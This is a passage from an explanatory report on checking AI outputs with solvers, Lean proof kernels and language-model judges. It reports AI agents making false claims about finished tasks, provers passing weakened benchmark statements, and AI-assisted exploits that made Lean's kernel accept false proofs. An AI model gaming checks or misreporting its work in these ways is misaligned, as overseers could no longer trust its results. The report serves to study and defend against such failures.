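| "You bought it 12 days ago, so you can return it." | Yes, if it was on final sale | Yes, if it wasn't | Open |
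| "You bought it 45 days ago, so you can't return it." | No | Yes | Follows |

The third answer omits whether the jacket was on final sale. A human reader might approve it because it is right for most jackets, but the solver finds the exception, and the gate can prompt the customer for that detail.

The last verdict depends on the second rule, which the policy implies but doesn't state. If the translator omits that rule, nothing in the logic forbids a return after 45 days, and the verdict changes to "open".

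Solvers are most useful when rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a park that gives older visitors a 40% discount. Visitors can pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with $15 of credits. The solver found this combination and returned "open", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

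### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

An and colleagues built the gate in this example, Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to companies that run chatbots. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven verdicts. Three match those in the table: valid, invalid and satisfiable (open). A fourth, impossible, means that the premises contradict each other or the policy. The other three mean that the translations disagree, that the input is too complex, or that the policy's variables cannot express some of the text. If an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict determines the overall result.

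AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation into logic may contain errors. To catch these errors, several language models translate each answer independently, and a solver checks whether their translations mean the same thing. By default, all three translations must agree before the system gives a verdict on the claim.

A "valid" verdict covers only the text that the gate translated into logic. In AWS's example, a student says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is fake, the gate may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but an application that reads only the verdict would miss that warning.

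AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. The closest published measurement, by An and colleagues, is of *soundness*, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong acceptances. This differs from accuracy in the usual sense, because a verifier that rejected every answer would score 100%. The score is also a measured rate, whereas soundness in the strict sense is a guarantee.

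The test used 1,689 statements from the ConditionalQA-logic dataset, of which 1,131 were valid. The table compares versions of Amazon's gate with language models acting as judges. The last column was calculated from the published counts.

| Verifier | Valid statements: accepted / not accepted | Other statements: accepted / not accepted | Soundness | Flawed share of accepted statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
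| Amazon's gate, all three translations agree | 169 / 962 | 10 / 548 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's gate, two of three agree | 191 / 940 | 14 / 544 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Amazon's gate, one translation | 317 / 814 | 27 / 531 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 / 731 | 35 / 523 | 97.9% | 8.0% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 622 / 509 | 49 / 509 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

With its default setting, the gate wrongly accepted 10 of the 1,689 statements (0.6%), which gives the 99.4% figure. To achieve this, it refused or left undecided 85% of the valid statements. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of statements it classified correctly, was 42.4%.

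The gate is clearly better than the judges at stopping flawed statements. It missed 1.8% of them, compared with 8.8% for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. But the advantage is much smaller for someone who relies on accepted statements, because the gate also rejects so many valid ones. Of the statements the gate accepted, 5.6% were flawed, compared with 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly four times as many valid statements as the gate did.

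Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong acceptances from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved the number of valid statements accepted. Disagreement between translators doesn't explain most of the refusals, because the gate turned away 814 valid statements even with a single translation.

The counts combine every verdict other than "valid", so the 962 may include many undecided claims that one question to the customer would settle. A company that sends undecided answers to its staff may find this acceptable, since the verifier still clears some answers automatically.

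### Errors in the rules themselves

An error in translating the policy can affect every later verdict, not just the verdict on one answer. AWS therefore gives customers a report that links each rule to the policy sentences it came from, and generates test cases for an expert to judge. Reviewing formal rules is difficult, however. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a user study in which reviewers were right 39% of the time on the hardest part of checking a policy change, and 93% of the time when they had a tool that summarised which requests the policy allowed.

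Access control policies specify who may read or change data. They are a useful test of translation because a solver can make an exact comparison between two policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked current models to write Cedar policies from prose in a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid code for more than 97% of 375 scenarios, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of meaning.

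In one scenario in *RAISE*, finance managers can make payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, but requests from the corporate network are exempt from the approval requirement. A translator can easily write this exemption as a separate permission. The resulting policy looks natural, but it lets managers on the network make payments at midnight because the exemption overrides both restrictions instead of one.

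The checks in that study came from AutoCedar, another automated system, so some of the failures may be errors in the checks. AutoCedar breaks requirements into small pieces, which a person or a model approves one at a time before another model writes the policy (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, *AutoCedar*, 2026). On 200 cases with independently prepared reference policies, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly.

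The choice of variables can cause errors that no later check will find. In one of AutoCedar's examples, a musician lets band members download her new album. If the translator records "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of any band can download it. The solver will confirm that the policy matches this reading, because no variable records which band a user belongs to.

### Logic into prose and back

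*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a way to look for translation errors without a reference translation. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into prose, and then translates that prose into logic again with no memory of the earlier steps. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a case in which they differ.

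Suppose the first formula for the returns policy, the one the shop would use, is correct, and the new prose says "a customer may return an item within 30 days unless it was on final sale". If the second formula says *days* < 30, the solver finds that the two formulas differ on day 30. This disagreement proves that at least one translation changed the meaning, even though the first formula is correct.

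Suppose the first translation drops the exception and produces "*returnable* if and only if *days* ≤ 30". An accurate translator will describe this as "a customer may return any item within 30 days" and turn that sentence back into the same formula. The formulas agree, but the gate would approve returns of final-sale items. The equivalence test never uses the original text, so it misses the first step's mistake when the later steps are accurate.

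The model can also misread a rule the same way twice. If the shop counts the 30 days from delivery but the model counts them from purchase, the new prose may still say "within 30 days", and the model will probably misread it again. Agreement is therefore only indirect evidence that the translation is faithful. It may still be useful, because a rule that is hard to translate in the third step was probably hard to translate in the first.

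The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Across both codes and both models, the formulas initially agreed in 57% of cases. When they disagreed, a model judged which step had failed and repaired it, up to three times per rule. These repairs raised agreement to 83%.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether agreement predicted fidelity by using a separate, smaller model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model labelled the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 31% of the others. The first figure was also 15% before repair, so repair doesn't seem to have increased agreement by forcing bad translations to match. However, the smaller model is unreliable on legal prose, so these percentages are not error rates.

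A human check supports the pattern only weakly. One of the researchers read 25 first formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. One of the 14 that had passed the round trip had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that had failed, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 21 were faithful. A gate that rejected every rule that failed the round trip would therefore have wrongly rejected eight of these 11.

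Repeated attempts did not settle 26 rules. Some needed a concept missing from the formal vocabulary, and others contained nested conditions or had limits that depended on another value. The back-translation sometimes restated exceptions as positive rules, which the next step encoded with the opposite meaning. The study also translated each rule separately, although statutes often define a term in one section and use it in another.

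### Verifiers with proofs

A translator can produce ordinary program code instead of formulas for a solver. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write verifiers in code for AI agents that handle customer requests. One rule requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original means of payment. Before the agent issues a refund, the verifier compares the account receiving the refund with the one used to pay and blocks the refund if they differ.

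To avoid relying on people to check all this code, the model can write the verifier, a formal specification of the policy, and a proof that the verifier accepts exactly what the specification allows. It writes all three in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Verifiers made this way performed nearly as well as Python versions that people had validated. On a set of telecom support tasks, the model Qwen3-30B scored 83.8% with the Lean verifiers, 87.7% with the Python ones, and 32.2% with no verifier.

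The proof rules out mismatches between the code and the specification, such as code that tests *days* < 30 when the specification requires *days* ≤ 30. It does not check whether the specification matches the written policy. If the specification omits the final-sale exception, the model can write code that also omits it and correctly prove that the two match. Bhat and colleagues therefore leave it to a person to compare the specification with the policy. A similar problem arises in mathematics when someone formalises the wrong theorem.

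Even a specification that matches the policy perfectly will lack any requirement the policy omits. In the telecom tasks, the policy let the agent add "at most" 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A verifier proved correct against the policy would therefore accept 1 GB. Python verifiers written from the policy alone raised the model's score from 32.2% to 42.1%. Adding rules the researchers derived from earlier runs raised it to 71.1%, so much of the improvement came from requirements that the policy did not state properly.

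### Vague terms, conflicting clauses and unknown facts

Suppose a shop accepts returns only of items "in good condition". The translator can create a true-or-false variable, *goodCondition*, but someone has to decide whether a jacket with a small scratch qualifies. In a gate like Amazon's, the language model that translates the answer sets the variable, and the solver treats that value as fact. The shop could instead define good condition as unworn with tags attached, which is easier to check but changes the policy.

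Vague policies can also make a verifier too strict. Bhat and colleagues wrote verifiers for a safety benchmark that requires agents to avoid, for example, "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". The benchmark doesn't define which information is necessary, so the verifiers were conservative. The safety score rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, but the agents became less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely.

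Other sentences have two readings, each of them precise. In the album example, "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer a separate right or limit downloads to a band member who is also the producer. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a formula if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. The certificate rules out many mistranslations, but it cannot show that the policy's author meant the reading that the formula matches.

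Conflicting clauses can lead the solver to accept an answer it would otherwise leave open. Suppose the shop adds "members may return any item within 30 days" without saying whether this includes final-sale items. A chatbot tells a member, "You bought the jacket 10 days ago, so you can return it." The new rule alone is enough to prove the claim, so the verdict is "valid", although the jacket may have been on final sale. If the answer also says the jacket was on final sale, one rule allows the return and another forbids it, so the verdict is "impossible".

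Testing whether all the rules can be true together would not reveal this conflict, because the rules pass if there is just one case in which they don't clash, such as a member returning an ordinary item after 10 days. The shop has to decide which clause takes priority. AutoCedar looks for such conflicts while building its checks and returns them to the reviewer. Otherwise, Cedar would apply its default, under which a prohibition overrides a permission.

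A solver also cannot check whether a premise is true. If a customer says that a jacket wasn't on final sale, the gate will approve the return even if the receipt shows that it was. The chatbot can also introduce a false premise. When a claim is open, AWS suggests asking the user, adding a caveat, or rewriting the answer to include the missing information. If the chatbot rewrites its answer as "it wasn't on final sale, so you can return it," the answer will pass whether or not the chatbot has checked that the jacket wasn't on final sale.

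The shop can reduce this risk by taking the premise from its order records instead of the conversation. Where they could, Bhat and colleagues read values directly from an agent's structured requests to other software, and they found no extraction errors in about 14,600 of them. The solver would still give the wrong verdict if a shop assistant had forgotten to mark the jacket as final sale.

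## Proof checkers and AI-written mathematics

The policy verifiers in *interwhen* came with proofs in Lean, which mathematicians also use. AI systems now produce Lean proofs far too long for anyone to read. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, puts Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI also put the result into Lean. Readers can examine the statement of each theorem themselves, but they depend on the checker for the proof.

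### A statement, a proof term and a kernel

In Lean, a statement is a *type*, and a proof is an expression of that type, called a *proof term*. For example, one proof term for "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", splits it into a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns them in reverse order.

Lean's *kernel*, the program that checks proof terms, works out the type of each part of a term. The input proves "P and Q", so its first half proves P, its second half proves Q, and the reversed pair proves "Q and P". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the function returned the halves in their original order, the result would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject the term because the types differ.

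Terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people and AI models mostly write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction", which Lean turns into terms. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, says that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every term they produce. For the same reason, a model can guess wildly while it searches for a proof. The part that users have to trust can stay small. The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

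A test suite could confirm that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² for a million values of *n*, while a Lean proof establishes it for every *n*.

### What acceptance assumes

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in its file and the files it imports. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, but any file can declare more, and a file that declares Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom can then prove it in one line. Authors can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems it relies on, so it exposes both shortcuts.

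Relying on an accepted proof also means assuming that the kernel implements Lean's logic correctly. Some proofs depend on the compiler too. The kernel can carry out a long calculation by rewriting expressions, but this may be slow. With *native evaluation*, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as machine code and records the result as an axiom. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the proof is only as reliable as the compiler and any library functions whose compiled code was written separately from their definitions.

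Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and its ordinary check does not protect against deliberate deception. The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

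In January 2026, a project to formalise the Prime Number Theorem and related results needed a proof of an inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated the inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof-writing system, soon proved the translated statement. But the translation was wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that the formula contained *n*^(3/2), and Lean evaluated 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1. For *n* = 100, the formal statement therefore used 100 instead of 1,000.

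Tao thought he had probably reviewed the translation too hastily because Lean had accepted it as well formed and it "looked" right. After another contributor pointed out the mistake, he approved a corrected statement, removed the proof and opened a new task for the intended inequality. He observes that a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy, but an AI tool may not.

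The mistake would probably have been found anyway, because later proofs in the project needed the intended inequality and would have failed with the wrong one. As Tao notes, this safeguard depends on the final theorem being stated correctly. No later proof uses that theorem, so only a reader can catch a mistake in its statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a mistake in a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formulation was weaker than Erdős had intended, which allowed the AI system Aristotle to solve the problem with a trivial proof. Nobody had noticed the difference until that proof appeared.

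### An audit of five benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI provers consist of statements to prove, and a prover scores a point whenever the proof checker's kernel accepts its proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. They ran automated checks on 13 published versions of these benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems, many of which appear in several versions.

Most of the checks look for traps in Lean's arithmetic. Lean's functions return a value for every input, so 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. A statement that divides by *x* may have an unintended meaning unless it also assumes that *x* isn't zero. When a check finds a risky pattern, it tries to prove that the problem cannot arise, and it reports the pattern only if this attempt fails.

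The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but 398 come with a certificate that a machine can verify, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. Half of these (199) concern axioms or placeholders that could let a prover cite a result instead of proving it, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. The other four benchmarks have 190 certified findings among 9,993 problems. Neither total is an error rate, because the same fault can recur in several versions and many faults of meaning have no mechanical certificate.

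Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe faults that require an understanding of the problem. The table gives examples of both kinds.

| Defect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the problem missing | The problem asks for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the formal version has only the inequality | A partial solution passes |
| Contradictory assumptions | A combinatorics problem forbids any smaller period, but one smaller period, apparently zero, always exists | A prover can derive anything |
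| Wrong kind of number | "Positive integers" becomes Lean's natural numbers, which include 0 | The statement may be false |
| Error in the source | The original problem swaps two variables in the solution of an equation | Even a faithful translation is false |

A small error in stating a theorem can leave a prover searching forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns positive integers, and a version that allows zero is false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

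False statements make provers look weaker than they are. The auditors chose 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable and corrected them by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

Weak statements raise benchmark scores instead of lowering them. ProofNet# is a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people corrected faulty statements. The provers the auditors tested had lower pass rates after ProofNet's weakened statements were repaired. Because the two effects can partly cancel out, a benchmark may produce a plausible score even if many of its statements are wrong.

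Finding mismatches in meaning between the informal and formal versions of a problem still takes human effort. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a reviewer would have had to dismiss about three false alarms for every real mismatch.

### Translations that compile but mean something else

Before Lean can check a proof, it has to *compile* the statement, which confirms that every name exists and that the types fit together. The faulty *n*^(3/2) passed this check. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often statements with the wrong meaning pass it. Eight AI systems translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different families agreed that its meaning was right. This criterion matched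 the majority verdict of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample.

The share of translations that compiled exceeded the share that the judges accepted by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for an agent that could use tools, with 87.2% of its translations compiling but only 57.7% passing the judges. People then reviewed all the agent's rejected translations and confirmed errors that accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 points, so at least 27% of its compiled translations were wrong.

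The agent compiled so many statements mainly because of feedback from Lean, but nearly half of the statements gained this way failed the judges' test of meaning. When Lean reports a type error, the model can fix the type without restoring the statement's meaning.

Newer models appear to make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A further review found translation errors in only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejections, so most of the gap between 83% and 100% came from the judge. Both reviewers were AI models, and one was Claude Opus 5.5, although Zhang and colleagues had validated the review against human labels for the agent's translations. The result suggests that compilation overstates fidelity less as translators improve. It also means that an older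 judge can become less reliable than the translator it checks.

### Faults in Lean itself

A fault in the kernel can do more damage than a single misstated theorem. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, any statement can be proved from it, so even a correctly stated theorem with an accepted proof could be false.

Some false successes occur because the proof never reaches the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for useful lemmas could report success even though the theorem had not passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

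In 2026, people working with AI models found several deeper faults. The table compares three of them.

| Fault | Trusted component that failed | Would a second check have caught it? | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug fixed on 22 July | The kernel, when hostile code ran beside it | Yes, even with the same kernel run separately | Not stated in the release notes |
| Kernel bug fixed on 28 July | The kernel alone | Yes, with an up-to-date independent checker | One hour |
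| Compiler mismatch described in September | The compiler | Independent checkers can't check such proofs, but the list of axioms reveals them | About 3 hours for one part, 5 days for the other |

Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a Lean bug that was fixed on 22 July 2026. The bug let a hostile program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in The Lean Language Reference, point out that such a program already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted, so the bug added little risk.

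The next bug was more serious because it could also be exploited when the kernel ran separately. It came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture states that if you start from any positive integer and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it.

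According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had skipped a check on part of one kind of data-type definition. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the error, but in this proof the definition went directly to the kernel. On 28 July, three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers released a corrected version the same day.

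A week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the disproof. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language from the official kernel, and it did make the check that the kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place where the kernel skipped the check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report of the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

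The compiler mismatch occurred in a function that extracts part of a text. On an extreme input, the compiled function and its logical definition gave different answers. Native evaluation accepted the compiled answer, which made a contradiction provable, and Trail of Bits used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The theorem's list of axioms included an extra entry from native evaluation, so anyone who inspected the list would have seen that the proof relied on the compiler.

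People kept looking and found more faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five definite soundness fixes, including those for both July bugs. Two of the five bugs affected people who re-checked proofs separately with only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists three more ways to prove a contradiction, all found by OpenAI's internal models.

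This makes at least eight definite fixes in under two months, not counting the compiler mismatch. The number does not show that Lean became less reliable, because the search for faults also became much more intensive. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

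### How to re-check a proof

Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. Someone first states the theorem in a separate, trusted file called the *challenge*. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code should do no harm, and exports the proof term to a file. Outside the sandbox, it loads that file, checks it with Lean's kernel, and checks that the proved statement matches the challenge. It also rejects any axiom its settings do not permit.

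Each part of this procedure guards against a different kind of failure. The fixed challenge stops a submission from redefining Lean's notation so that a theorem looks right but states something else. Isolation would have defeated the first July bug by keeping the hostile code from reaching the kernel. The limit on axioms blocks proofs that depend on native evaluation, including the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes an option to run nanoda alongside the official kernel. Using both would have stopped the Collatz disproof if nanoda was up to date.

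None of this helps if the challenge is wrong. If the project's faulty inequality had been the challenge, comparator would have accepted AlphaProof's proof of it. A challenge can also leave a definition to the solver. In one of Reservoir's examples, the solver must define a number called `large` and prove it is greater than 37, and comparator accepts 38. That is harmless, but if a problem asks for a solution to an equation and the solver may define what counts as a solution, the statement can lose its meaning. Whoever writes the challenge must therefore set every definition that matters.

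The Collatz case shows that an independent checker can add protection even if it has bugs. The disproof passed only because each program had a different bug, and a user with current software would have needed only one working check to reject it. One of the bugs fixed in the September release is stronger evidence against relying on two checkers, because nanoda and the official kernel had both accepted the same false proof.

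How independent a checker looks on paper is also a poor predictor of whether it will catch a kernel bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean shared the kernel's bug in July, while nanoda did not. In the case fixed in September, nanoda shared the kernel's mistake, and Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not. Running the current versions of all three programs together would probably have stopped both false proofs.

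Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, makes such combinations easier to choose. According to a forum post by Breitner (2026), it had five checkers in February 2026, three of them complete kernels. By late November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The Arena ran them on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen entries, including nanoda and the official kernel, rejected all 97. Nine accepted at least one, and the other twelve accepted none but failed to give a verdict on some. A perfect score mainly shows that a checker handles known kinds of fault, since somebody had to think of each test.

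A second check takes little computing time. The checker nanoda needs about 16 minutes of it for mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. But requiring every checker to agree increases wrong rejections. lean4lean rejected 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a large file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

Developers can also try to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a proof checker for Lean, written in Lean partly for this purpose, and proves parts of the kernel's design correct. Such a proof could rule out whole classes of bugs, not just the ones testers think of. But it still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic and of the program that checks the proof.

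### How the guarantee compares

For ordinary mathematical work, Lean gives a far stronger guarantee than the verifiers for software patches, security or accessibility. Those verifiers accept many flawed outputs, whereas Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof. The kernel bugs fixed in July and September required deliberately constructed input, so a model writing ordinary Lean code is very unlikely to trigger one.

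The guarantee is weaker against a prover that searches for faults, since AI models have now helped find several. Even then, a false proof would have to get past a fixed challenge, a limit on axioms, isolation and more than one up-to-date kernel. Developers have fixed published faults within hours or days of a report. Nobody can measure how many unknown faults remain, so a short record of fast repairs doesn't show that the miss rate is zero.

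With these precautions, the statement is the more likely source of error. At least 27% of one agent's compiled translations had the wrong meaning, and no kernel could have detected these errors. Newer translators do better, but anyone who wants to rely on the theorem still has to read its statement.

Checking that a formal statement says what was intended is unusually manageable in mathematics. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, powers and addition, so a reader can check it carefully and leave the 13 million lines of proof to Lean's kernel. A statement about fluid flow takes more work, because the reader also has to check the definitions of a smooth solution and of the permitted starting conditions. A refund policy's specification may have dozens of clauses, and no standard library defines its formal terms. The kernel would check the proofs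 equally strictly in all three cases, but a user could be much surer of having proved the right thing about Fermat's equation than about the refunds.

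## Language models as verifiers

Lean's kernel can check millions of lines of proof, but it cannot check many of the requirements in the earlier cases, such as whether a text alternative fits its image, a returned jacket is in good condition, or a patch suits its project. Language models can help check such requirements in two ways.

A language model used as a verifier, called a *judge*, reads the output alongside the standard or a *rubric* (a list of criteria) and gives a verdict. A judge that can interpret images may notice that "Man posting a letter" is the wrong text alternative for a picture of a woman with a vitamin box, which the accessibility checker axe-core cannot do. But a judge isn't guaranteed to check any requirement correctly, even a simple one. For example, it may overlook an image that has no text alternative, whereas a short program will find every such image.

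In the second approach, a model writes a program, and the program gives the verdicts. ARCHER's checks on building designs work this way. The program applies the same rules to every output, and people can read and test it. If the model misunderstood the standard, however, the program will repeat that mistake on every output it affects.

### Planted defects in network records

When AI agents reconfigure a computer network, each may control only some of the routers that direct its traffic. An agent can change its own routers correctly while traffic still fails to arrive elsewhere. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built a gate that checks whether the whole job is done. It collects readings from the routers in a *dossier*, along with each reading's source, its time and the command that produced it. Fixed rules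 check the dossier, and a language model judges whether the readings support the result the operator wanted. The job counts as complete only if the dossier passes both checks.

To test the model's contribution, the researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. Every copy had one visible defect:

- an outdated snapshot of the network
- output from a command that the dossier did not declare
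- a reading that a later reading contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router

The gate's fixed rules did not cover these defects, so all 24 altered dossiers passed those rules. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then assessed all 30 dossiers three times each, in random order and without being told which were altered.

Both models consistently accepted every dossier across repetitions, but 144 of their 180 verdicts were wrong. Their verdicts gave no information about which dossiers were flawed, so the gate would have worked just as well without them.

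A rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones. The checker had an advantage, because the researchers had written its rules for these four defects and did not show them to the models. It would probably miss any other kind of defect. The altered dossiers also came from only six network tasks, and larger models might have done better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules should handle any defect that people can define precisely. The main reason to use a model is to help with defects that nobody anticipated, and their experiment doesn't test this.

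There is some evidence that a language model can catch errors in another model's output. In a trial described in *Theorist Toolbox*, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory, and a second model instructed to refute them caught three false claims. This is a single worked example, in a draft whose mathematics the author has not verified. Still, a specific objection is easier to use than an approval, because a person can check whether the objection is right.

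### Did the web agent finish its task?

A computer-use agent carries out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. Its verifier has to work from a record of actions and screenshots that may run to hundreds of steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge that took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments to design.

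Suppose a user asks an agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The Universal Verifier first has a model write a rubric from the request alone, because a model that wrote and scored the rubric in one step tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. The criteria should not include anything the user didn't ask for, and they should not overlap, because the agent would then lose points several times for one early mistake. The criterion about ordinary blueberries applies only if organic ones are unavailable.

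The verifier then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. A model given every screenshot at once can overlook the one that matters, and the last few screenshots may not include it. The verifier scores the rubric with and without the screenshots, which helps expose false claims by the agent. It also looks for side effects the user did not request, such as an extra item in the basket.

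The verifier gives a *process* score for how well the agent acted in the circumstances and an *outcome* verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent shopping for blueberries finds the right ones but has no password for the login page, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The outcome verdict is the one needed to decide whether to rely on the agent's work.

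To measure errors, in-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

| Judge | Model | In-house set: failures accepted / successes rejected | Browserbase set: failures accepted / successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% |
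| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the lowest miss rate on both sets, but it rejects almost a third of the successes. Its developers measured their progress on the in-house set, so the 8% miss rate on the Browserbase set is the better estimate for new runs. Rosset and colleagues attribute its advantage to its design, and the table supports this because the other judges do worse even with the same model. The model also matters, since replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut WebVoyager's miss rate by more than half on both sets, although it also raised the false-alarm rate.

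The published rates imply that about one in six runs in the Browserbase set succeeded. More than a third of the runs the Universal Verifier accepted were therefore failures according to the annotators' labels.

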